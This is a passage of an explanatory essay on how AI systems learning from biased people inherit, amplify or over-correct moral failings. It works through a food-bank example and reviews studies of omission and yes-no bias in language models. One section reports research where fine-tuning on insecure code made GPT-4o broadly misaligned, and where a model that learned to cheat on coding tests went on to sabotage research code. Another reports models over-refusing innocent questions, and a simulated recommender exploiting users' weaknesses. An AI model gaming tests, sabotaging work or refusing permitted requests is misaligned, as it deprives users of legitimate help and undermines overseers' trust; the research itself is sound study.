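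The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The omission bias reappeared, and most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was turned round. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, turning the question round changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

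The models also looked more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good. But 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. On those figures, all of their additional altruism came from cases where the altruistic option required no action. A food bank that asked such a model whether to keep delivering to a remote farm would be advised to continue, but it might be advised against starting the same deliveries.

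Simple copying can't explain all of these results. The models' omission bias is a stronger form of a human tendency, but Cheung and colleagues found no lean towards "no" in people comparable to the one in models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests, but found that models leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Some failings do seem to carry over directly. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

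Earlier studies used the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, to compare models with people. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but might make more uncompromising decisions than people. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, generated 6,500 such scenarios and put them to models in ten languages. They found that almost all the models' preferences differed greatly from people's, and that Llama 3 preferred to save fewer lives.

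Those findings are hard to interpret, because the way a question presents its options can change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected responses, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues' second and third studies are stronger evidence, because in them the researchers asked about the same decision in more than one form.

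### Which stage of training is responsible

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the ordinary chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not.

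This points to chatbot fine-tuning as the source, and the results from Centaur strengthen the case. Centaur was also fine-tuned, but on people's behavior in experiments. In this comparison, copying people's recorded choices did less damage than training a chatbot to behave in ways its company and users approved of. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees one well-written answer at a time cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been phrased the other way round.

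Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. They studied two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had changed differently during fine-tuning. One of these was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, scaled from −1 to 1, fine-tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32.

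The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the examples originally used for the other. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. A comparison of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned supported this result.

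The two studies are compatible if pretraining creates tendencies that hardly show until fine-tuning brings them out. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias that later affects observed behaviour. Llama 3.1 could then appear unbiased after pretraining and still be disposed to develop an omission bias when fine-tuned into a chatbot. A model that has only been pretrained may also answer questions so erratically that a bias is hard to see.

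Neither study is conclusive about moral failings. Cheung and colleagues' fourth study covered only one family of models, and Itzhak and colleagues used small models and tested mostly non-moral biases such as anchoring. Still, a developer who replaced biased raters with better ones could not assume the problem was gone, because the next round of fine-tuning might bring out another failing the model learned in pretraining.

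### Whether newer models do it too

The models in Cheung and colleagues' studies are now old. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias in thirteen models, some much newer. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. One version asks whether the driver will have the friend do it. The other says the friend is about to do it and asks whether the driver will stop him. Answering "no" to both favours inaction whatever happens to the deer, and answering "yes" to both favours action. Answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other expresses a consistent view about whether the deer should be put down.

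| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent in each of the first two columns, so a gap between them indicates a preference. Gemma, Claude and Qwen clearly favour inaction. Grok 4.3 is often inconsistent but doesn't favour inaction overall. Within a family, larger models did better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 chose inaction both times in 49.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 11.0 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

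These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected 218 difficult scenarios, on which simulated philosophers disagreed, from a pool of 657. Across eight of the models, the average rate of double inaction was about 30 per cent on the selected scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample from the pool. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since inaction always means answering "no". No people took the test, so it can't show whether a model is more biased than humans are.

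Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes of a model's bias towards answering "yes" or "no". Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 moral dilemmas with different amounts of reasoning. Across 1.35 million trials, Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. The bias scores range from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

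With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall score of −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the order of the answers for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same measure, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label stood for it. An ordinary check that reversed the question would have missed this bias, which was the model's largest.

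More reasoning often helped. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall score 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's pull towards the affirmative from 0.42 to 0.22. Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum level of reasoning. But all 23 combinations of model and setting had at least one score detectably different from zero. With so many scores, a few would differ from zero by chance, though not scores as large as −0.70 or 0.42.

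The wording effects that Cheung and colleagues found therefore persist in models released in 2026, but their form varies between models. There is less evidence on omission bias, because Huang did not measure it separately and Lee and colleagues did not test the latest flagship models. Huang's results also suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from the form of the answer. When models stated a decision in their own words, 97.5 per cent of their responses clearly chose one course of action, and those decisions broadly matched the same models' numerical ratings.

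Instructions to avoid bias have mixed effects. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced this tendency but slightly worsened errors of judgement such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The researchers also identified a direction in the models' internal activity for each kind of bias and subtracted it while the model ran. Biased responses fell by 26 to 32 per cent, but in Qwen the correction for judgement biases lowered scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

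### From one bad habit to a bad character

A model can also learn more misconduct than its training data contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were badly misaligned. Its answers included the claim that machines should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

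One plausible explanation is that training favours whichever account of the examples was already more probable. Suppose an agent learns from records in which an assistant secretly spoils parcel plans. The assistant might wish people harm in general, in which case it would also lie, threaten people and give dangerous advice, or it might be decent except when handling parcel plans. Both accounts fit the records equally well, so if human writing makes the first ten times as probable as the second, it is still ten times as probable after training.

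A test in the same paper fits this explanation. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed programs, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The flaws were there because the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, so the examples were not evidence of bad character in the assistant.

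Other researchers turned this observation into a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that openly asks for the misconduct, then removes it when the model goes into use. A food bank could put "give way to whoever is at the desk" at the top of the volunteer's biased records, train the agent on them, and then run it without that line. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and then began to misbehave more widely, including by sabotaging research code. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent.

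However, the model still cheated in nearly every attempt at those tests. The label limits how the model generalises from the misconduct, but the model still learns the misconduct itself and may repeat it when a later request resembles the label. Someone also has to recognise misconduct before labelling it. Insecure code and rigged tests are easy to identify, but a food bank that has never noticed its volunteers' partiality would leave the affected records unlabelled. These experiments also used flagrant misconduct, so they don't show that a volunteer's mild partiality would spread in the same way.

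### When many flawed teachers are better than one

Training on imperfect people can also produce a model that outperforms all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000. The model reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always played the move it assigned the highest probability. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's.

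The volunteer's figures show when a vote helps. She picks the needier of two strangers outside 75 times out of 100 when their needs differ by one point, but only 25 times when a household two points less needy is at the desk. Suppose many volunteers have exactly the same rates but err independently in each case:

| Situation | One volunteer is right | A majority of 5 is right | A majority of 25 is right |
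|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers outside, needs one point apart | 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Less needy household at the desk | 25% | 10% | 0.3% |

The vote removes the misreadings and makes the pull of the desk almost absolute. Averages behave in a similar way. If each person's estimate of a household's claim contains a shared error b and an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of an average over n people is

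b² + σ²/n

If people share an error of three points and their individual judgments vary around it with a standard deviation of two, one person's expected squared error is 13. Averaging the judgments of a hundred people reduces it to 9.04, and averaging a million leaves it just above 9.

People often share the same moral failings. Members of a society learn the same excuses from one another, and they may all gain from the same unfair arrangement. Psychologists expect to find omission bias, for example, in most groups they test. People also get less correction for moral mistakes than chess players get for bad moves. A player who makes a bad move usually loses the game and may find out why, but a volunteer who passes over a family waiting outside never learns what happened to them. The people with most reason to object may not be among those whose writing or ratings train the model.

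Some failings cancel out. When only one of five volunteers has a friend in a pairing, the other four can outvote her. But a family new to the town has no friends among the volunteers, so favouritism never helps it, and it loses the vote whenever at least three of the volunteers know the other household.

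## When a correction removes a value instead of an error

Suppose the food bank notices its volunteers' favouritism and trains its agent to give friends and relatives no extra weight. The agent then allocates parcels well, so the food bank lets volunteers use it to plan their own time. One volunteer has a single free evening for a hospital visit. Her sister is in one ward with a broken leg, and a sicker stranger with no visitors is in another. The agent tells her to visit the stranger. It has applied the same correction as before, but this time it has removed something she values.

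This is over-correction. Ranked logs can cause it by pushing a sound correction too far, as when the agent stopped choosing friends altogether. In the hospital visit, however, there was nothing to correct. Over-correction can be harder to spot than favouritism copied from the demonstrators, because an agent that ignores family ties may look fairer than the people who trained it.

### Three disputed dispositions

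Many psychologists regard omission bias as an error. Their best argument is a comparison between a harmful act and an otherwise identical omission. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Omission bias can also lead to more deaths. If a disease kills ten children in 10,000 and the vaccine against it kills five, parents who refuse the vaccine because they could not bear to cause a death double their child's risk of death.

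Many ethicists think the distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions is sound. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. If letting people die were as bad as killing them, refusing to operate would be five times as bad as operating, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon must refuse. People can also fully follow a rule against causing harm, while nobody can prevent every harm. Rachels's example doesn't refute this view, because the distinction may make no difference when both men want the boy dead and still matter when the surgeon wants everyone to live.

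Critics of partiality argue that hunger hurts a stranger as much as a friend, and that favouritism helps people who already have well-placed friends. Defenders reply that someone who gave your troubles no more weight than a stranger's would hardly be your friend. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of them his wife. Williams said that if the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose her, he has "one thought too many". Most people who agree with Williams would still sack an official who gave public contracts to his wife, so a large part of this dispute is about which role a person is in.

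The volunteer who favours whoever is at the desk gives more to people she can see. Peter Singer argues against this using the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes, and Singer sees no reason why the duty should weaken if the child is thousands of miles away. The best reply is that when the volunteer turns away a man asking for food, she does something to him face to face that she does not do to a household she has never met. She can also see what he needs, while a form may be out of date, but better forms would remove that second reason.

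Lee and colleagues summarize the last two disputes in their instructions for simulated philosophers. The utilitarian has to count everyone's well-being impartially, while the care ethicist has to attend to concrete relationships and put vulnerable people's needs ahead of "abstract or distant concerns". A learner that treats every departure from one set of instructions as an error will remove conduct that the other philosopher considers good.

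### Measuring a preference for inaction without taking sides

Lee and colleagues designed their test, OMIT, to measure omission bias without settling the philosophical dispute. They had GPT-5 write two versions of each of 680 dilemmas that have no clear answer. Doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions, as with the injured deer. In another pair, a struggling person owes money to a relative who is now very successful. In one version the debtor has not started to repay it, and in the other a transfer will go through in the morning unless the debtor cancels it. The rules forbid versions in which the agent's boss has set things in motion, because a model might then do nothing out of deference.

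A smaller language model then answered each pair five times, once each as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist (who asks which action nobody could reasonably reject). Lee and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one persona favoured the same outcome in both versions and another consistently favoured the opposite. The utilitarian and the Kantian were on opposite sides in 166 of the 218 remaining pairs.

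The researchers use the personas to select pairs, not to decide which answer is right, and they test models without any persona. The more the personas disagreed about a pair, the more often models chose inaction both times. Selecting the longest scenarios instead did not reliably raise this rate, so the personas' disagreement reflected something other than length.

Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions for reducing the bias. These are averages over eight models:

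| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the situation reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning cut double inaction by 16 percentage points, but consistent answers rose by only eight. Double action rose by the other eight, so about half of the apparent improvement was a new bias in the opposite direction. A developer who tracked only double inaction would have missed this. The last two instructions backfired, perhaps because a model that has already said "no" goes on to justify it. Individual models also differed from the averages. Asking for a principle first raised the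 smallest Llama model's rate of double inaction from 49 to 90 per cent.

Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better, but they assume that a principled judge will favour the same outcome in both versions of a scenario. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may favour different outcomes. In the scenario about the injured deer, a driver might believe that he should not have an animal killed, and also that he should not stop a friend who sincerely disagrees. He would answer "no" twice for good reasons, and OMIT would count him as biased. The same assumption shaped the choice of scenarios, because when the researchers looked for philosophical conflict, they ignored the Kantian persona's answers whenever it answered "no" twice.

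The debt scenario is a better test because nobody else's decision is at stake, and it is hard to think of a principle that forbids both starting the transfer and cancelling it. OMIT therefore gives good evidence that models are reluctant to disturb whatever is already happening, but whether that reluctance is an error depends on the scenario.

A food bank example could remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose software randomly assigns each parcel overnight to one of two households, one with need 7 and the other with need 5, and tells neither. In the morning, a volunteer may switch the parcel. Nobody has promised it to either household, so switching would not take it from a family that was counting on it. If she never switches, she serves an average of six points of need per parcel instead of a possible seven, and a principle against causing harm would not explain her choice.

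### Four tests for an error

People who call a disposition an error usually appeal to one of four tests. The table applies them to the three disputed cases.

| Test | Acts and omissions | Friends and family | People one can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes with irrelevant wording | Catches anyone whose answer flips when the same act gets a new name | Hiding names changes the choice, but the dispute is about whether they matter | A photograph changes the choice, but the dispute is about whether seeing someone matters |
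| It rests on a false belief | Catches "leaving things alone costs nobody anything" | Catches "my friend needs it more" if she doesn't | Catches "people who come in are needier" if they aren't |
| Others agree that it is an error | Psychologists and ethicists disagree | Most people agree about public duties but not private life | No settled view |
| The person disowns it on reflection | Varies from person to person | Likely at work, unlikely at home | May depend on where the person reflects |

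The wording test can reveal an inconsistency without showing how to fix it. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and named the price they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

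Someone also has to decide which differences are irrelevant. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong retells a joke about a diner who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would accept the rule that the diner breaks, which is that an option you don't take should not affect your choice between the others. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks the same rule, because she would take a smaller slice if the largest were gone. A learner that enforced the rule would treat her politeness as an error.

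False beliefs are easier to deal with. Infante and colleagues are sceptical of most attempts to correct people's choices, but they accept an example about energy bills. Several suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. This can reasonably be called a mistake because the options can be ranked by price, regardless of anyone's opinion.

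The volunteer's choices may rest partly on such a mistake. Suppose she says she adds 3.4 points for people at the desk because their forms tend to understate their need. The food bank makes some home visits and finds that the forms are equally accurate for everyone. After studying the results, she adds only one point for being at the desk. The other 2.4 points seem to have come from a false belief, so the learner can justify removing them by her own standards, unless she was just trying to please whoever showed her the figures. Facts about need can't settle whether the learner should keep the remaining point.

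Agreement helps only if the learner looks at what people approve of as well as what they do. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is common although few people would defend it. Their system records separately how often people do something and whether they think it is permissible. Silence is harder to interpret. In another of their examples, a child sees someone throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor and nobody objects. The child can't tell whether customers are allowed to do this or are supposed to. A learner at a food bank where nobody has ever complained about the desk has a similar problem. People can also agree because they all share a failing or benefit from it.

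### Preferences about one's own preferences

The remaining test is to ask the person. Armstrong proposes that a learner should start with the preferences a person's choices reveal, then correct only for what that person regards as a bias. He distinguishes two kinds of preferences that people have about their own preferences. Some concern influences they would rather not have, such as a prejudice they dislike in themselves. Others concern how they want to make decisions, for example consistently over time.

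These preferences can conflict, so people also need preferences about them. The dinner guest may endorse the rule about unchosen options in general and still endorse breaking it to be polite. In Armstrong's model, the higher-level preference takes priority. He admits that this is a simplification, since someone who wants to stop procrastinating might not want to if she would lose too much of her imagination. He doesn't know how to weigh one against the other.

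The proposal handles the hospital visit well. The volunteer would be embarrassed to learn how many parcels went to her friends, but she wouldn't be embarrassed about visiting her sister. The proposal also allows for one person to regard her reluctance to act as cowardice and another to regard the same reluctance as a principle.

But a system that asks people what they endorse can influence their answers by how it words the question. The same volunteer might disown one tendency when asked "Should a crying child be able to push a needier family down the list?" and the opposite tendency when asked "Should we send a crying child away hungry?" Armstrong suggests learning from data that the system could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. However, the volunteer may have said nothing about the desk that year, and if the system asks what she would have said,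 it can influence her again. He therefore recommends staying close to people's strongest preferences about preferences.

### The search for an inner rational agent

Even without manipulation, people may reach different answers on reflection in different contexts. Economists have debated this problem under the name "preference purification", which means working out what people would have chosen without errors in reasoning.

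Infante and colleagues discuss a method for a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model to those answers in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives losses too much weight, then sets both distortions to zero and uses the rest of the model to choose a treatment. A learner does the same when it separates a demonstrator's reward function from her planner and gives the reward function to a better planner.

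Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays at the front. With unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, Joe would know exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what it would do to his health, but he might still find no answer to which matters more. If so, he could follow his inclination without making an error of reasoning, even though that inclination would still depend on the display.

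The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would rather have the fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered with a version of the story in which Joe also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria, he would regret having brought only enough money for the fruit. Asking which of the two is the real Joe doesn't help, because the answer may also depend on where he is.

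The volunteer could be like Joe. She rejects her habit of favouring people at the desk when she reads the statistics in the office, but she might reject the statistics when she faces a tired man with a child. Calling the office the better place to reflect is another normative assumption.

Cass Sunstein, who defends policies that nudge people towards better choices, finds it plausible that people have prior preferences that biases stop them from satisfying. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sugden's reply that this idea has no basis in psychology. Defining a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were consistent would avoid the psychological claim, but it wouldn't settle how much the mug is worth to students, who could consistently value it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

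This argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes. When the volunteer misreads a 7 as a 1, there is a right answer and she got it wrong. But there may be no hidden value for a learner to discover behind the last point she gives to people at the desk. The food bank would then be making a decision about her choices, and describing the result as what she really wanted would be misleading.

### Paternalism

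Purification appeals to policymakers partly because it makes interference sound like help. Infante and colleagues contrast it with limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent openly overrules the child, who wants the chocolate and isn't making a mistake. But someone who calls an adult's choice an error can claim to be carrying out the adult's own wishes.

Horter and colleagues accept that their method risks paternalism. They appeal to experiments on human irrationality, and also argue that people's mental shortcuts shouldn't pass into a language model without scrutiny, because its users may accept its advice with little questioning.

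A model can repeat a mistake to millions of people, and they may accept it with little questioning. That is a good reason to correct answers that everyone can recognise as wrong. But the same risk applies to a mistaken correction, such as when a developer wrongly removes the distinction between acts and omissions.

The appeal to experiments is weaker for moral choices. Psychologists have documented omission bias for decades, and their experiments show that people judge acts and omissions differently. But a developer would also need a moral argument to show that people are wrong to do so. Only a careless reading of Horter and colleagues' defence would permit a developer to remove the bias on the basis of the experiments alone.

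The food bank can also overrule the volunteer without claiming that she made an error. The parcels belong to the charity, and other families go hungry when she departs from its policy. Stopping her for their sake isn't paternalism, because paternalism means overruling someone for her own good. The food bank can tell her openly that need decides who gets a parcel, and leave her free to value presence in the rest of her life. The agent should then apply the rule to parcels and not infer anything from it about hospital visits.

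### Knowing someone's weaknesses

Even a correct account of someone's irrationalities can do harm if the wrong system has it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. The system earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

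P = e^(−x − y)

where x measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and y how far its tricks are from the user's weaknesses. Both are squared distances. The user gains 10 − 100x from watching, compared with doing something else, so the tricks contribute nothing of value.

Suppose one video has an x of 0.05 and a y of 0.6. The user would finish it 52 per cent of the time and gain 5. Another has an x of 0.3 and a y of 0.05. The user would finish it 70 per cent of the time and lose 20. A system that optimises only for finished videos will recommend the second.

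In a simulation of 150 users, a system that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses persuaded them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 on average. When a system always picked the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46 per cent but gained about 3. Two other systems were set to maximise completed videos, one starting with information about preferences and the other with information about weaknesses. They were equally persuasive, but the one that started with preferences did less harm. Both came to behave like the fully informed system as they learned the information they had lacked, so lacking information about weaknesses protected users only temporarily.

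Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it is better to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. The simulation supports the first claim only under its assumptions that tricks are worthless to users and that the system's goal differs from theirs. The second claim counts against any method that infers a demonstrator's values by modelling their biases. Their advice is also hard to follow, because they accept in the same paper that behaviour reveals values only with extra assumptions.

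A designer can reduce the risk by controlling access to the model of the biases. The food bank needs to know that presence at the desk is worth 3.4 points to its volunteer to correct her record, but its fundraising software doesn't. If that software were rewarded for donations, it could learn to show donors whichever child they would find hardest to refuse, even if that child's family needed little.

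### Correct, keep or ask

A designer who finds a suspicious disposition can correct it, keep it or ask about it. Correction is right when a fact settles the matter, as it does for misread forms, false beliefs about who is needier, and answers that change when the same act gets a new name. The designer should keep a disposition, such as the one behind the visit to the sister, if the person stands by it wherever she reflects on it and it deprives nobody of something they are owed. The designer should also label each correction or exemption with the decisions it covers, so that a rule for parcels isn't applied to family life.

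Before asking about the remaining cases, the designer should check whether the answer would change any decision. After the home visits, the volunteer's preference for people at the desk was worth one point. If a household at the desk has a need of 4 and an absent household has a need of 6, the absent household gets the parcel whether that point reflects a value or an error.

Suppose instead that the home visits had changed nothing and all 3.4 points were still in dispute. As before, a wrong guess costs two points on each such parcel if the agent keeps them and 1.4 if it removes them. If q is the probability that they are a value, then

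average loss from correcting = 1.4 × q

average loss from keeping = 2 × (1 − q)

Suppose holding a meeting to settle the question is as bad as losing 30 points of need, and the answer will apply to 100 such parcels. Asking then loses 0.3 points per parcel, which is less than the expected loss from guessing whenever q is between about 21 and 85 per cent. If the answer will apply to 1,000 parcels, asking is worthwhile between about 2 and 98 per cent. The designer can't get q from the volunteer's record and has to estimate it from what people say about such cases, but a rough estimate is enough when the range is this wide.

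The food bank should ask the volunteer the question both at the desk and away from it, and word it both ways round. It should also ask the households, including some that never come in, because they bear the consequences of her choices. If she gives the same answer everywhere, the learner has good evidence of what she values, although the food bank may still decide to allocate its parcels by need. If her answer depends on where she is, asking her again won't help. The food bank then has to choose a rule and announce it as its own. Until it does, the agent should leave those parcels for a person to allocate.

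## Testing what was learned before relying on it

A learned reward can predict people's choices well and still lead an agent to act badly. Suppose the food bank checks one against 1,000 new verdicts from its supervisor. The reward correctly predicts 931 of the 950 verdicts in which both households are strangers, but is wrong on all 50 that involve a friend. Its overall accuracy is 93 per cent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, high accuracy on new comparisons can coexist with systematic failure on one group of cases. Checking the reward against the volunteer's own choices would be worse, because a learner that had absorbed her favouritism would score higher for predicting it.

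An agent also changes the cases on which its reward has to be right, because it looks for whatever scores highest, and that may be something nobody has compared. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites several lines of research in which accuracy on familiar comparisons did not ensure good behaviour afterwards.

### Testing the agent

The most direct check is to have the agent draw up a plan, without carrying it out, and ask someone to judge it. If the plan is bad, the food bank should also use the learned reward to score a plan it knows is good. Tien and colleagues made this comparison with the robot that moved food towards the back of a patient's head. That robot scored 277 under the learned reward and −27 under the true reward, while a robot trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129. So the first robot had pursued its reward competently, but the reward was wrong. If the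 good behaviour had scored higher under the learned reward, the fault would have been in the robot's training.

A second reward model can reveal cases that the first one gets wrong. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained mainly to be harmless refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another, not used in training, penalised them. The problem did not arise on a set of harmful requests, where refusing was correct, so testing only on such requests would have missed it. Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence, since both may have learned from people with the same failing.

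Paired cases can show which feature an agent is following. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin shows which goal the agent learned. The food bank can show its agent two forms, record the choice, then change one fact that should not matter and see whether the choice changes.

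*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares a short set of test questions to a driving test, and proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify an agent's values across infinitely many environments. The food bank can write such a test with four questions if need scores are whole numbers, the agent always takes the higher-scoring option, and its reward is need plus w for presence at the desk and f for friendship.

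| Household with need 5 | Household with need 6 | What choosing the 6 shows |
|---|---|---|
| friend at the desk | stranger outside | w + f is below 1 |
| stranger at the desk | friend outside | w − f is below 1 |
| friend outside | stranger at the desk | f − w is below 1 |
| stranger outside | friend at the desk | −w − f is below 1 |

If the agent chooses the household with a need of 6 every time, the absolute values of w and f add up to less than one point, so it will choose the needier household whenever two needs differ. An agent that shuns friends, with an f of −2 and a w of zero, fails the second and fourth questions. Ties should be counted separately, because even a weight of 0.1 decides every tie. The four questions also don't test for a weight on anything else, such as distance from town.

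### A bias that actions cannot reveal

The food bank can question its agent as often as it likes, but it has a harder time testing the people who taught the agent. Biechy and colleagues ask whether an observer can detect a person's bias from the person's actions alone.

They use a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A person repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that she doesn't know, and revises her beliefs after each success or failure. She chooses by Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw. For example, the volunteer might decide each day which of four streets to visit, where a visit succeeds if she finds a family in need. The observer sees which street she picks but not how the visit went.

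Suppose she misjudges visits in a fixed way. She recognises 75 per cent of the successes and mistakes 15 per cent of the failures for successes. A street where visits succeed 60 per cent of the time then seems to her to succeed at a rate of

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51

Suppose an unbiased volunteer works in another town, where that street really does succeed 51 per cent of the time and the other streets' true rates also match the first volunteer's impressions. If both volunteers start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to pick any given street on the first day and to count the visit as a success. They are therefore equally likely to hold any given beliefs on the second day, and the same argument applies to each later day. Any given sequence of choices is thus as probable for one volunteer as for the other, so a test that tries to tell them apart using only their choices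 must be wrong at least 50 per cent of the time for one of them.

The distortion can even reverse the ranking of the streets. If she recognises 30 per cent of successes and mistakes 80 per cent of failures for successes, a street with a true success rate of 60 per cent seems to succeed 50 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 20 per cent seems to succeed 70 per cent of the time. She will come to favour the worst street, and her choices will look the same as those of a sensible volunteer in a town where that street is the best.

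Biechy and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations. With histories of 25 to 800 rounds, two kinds of classifier and the best possible statistical rule were each correct about 50 per cent of the time. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better.

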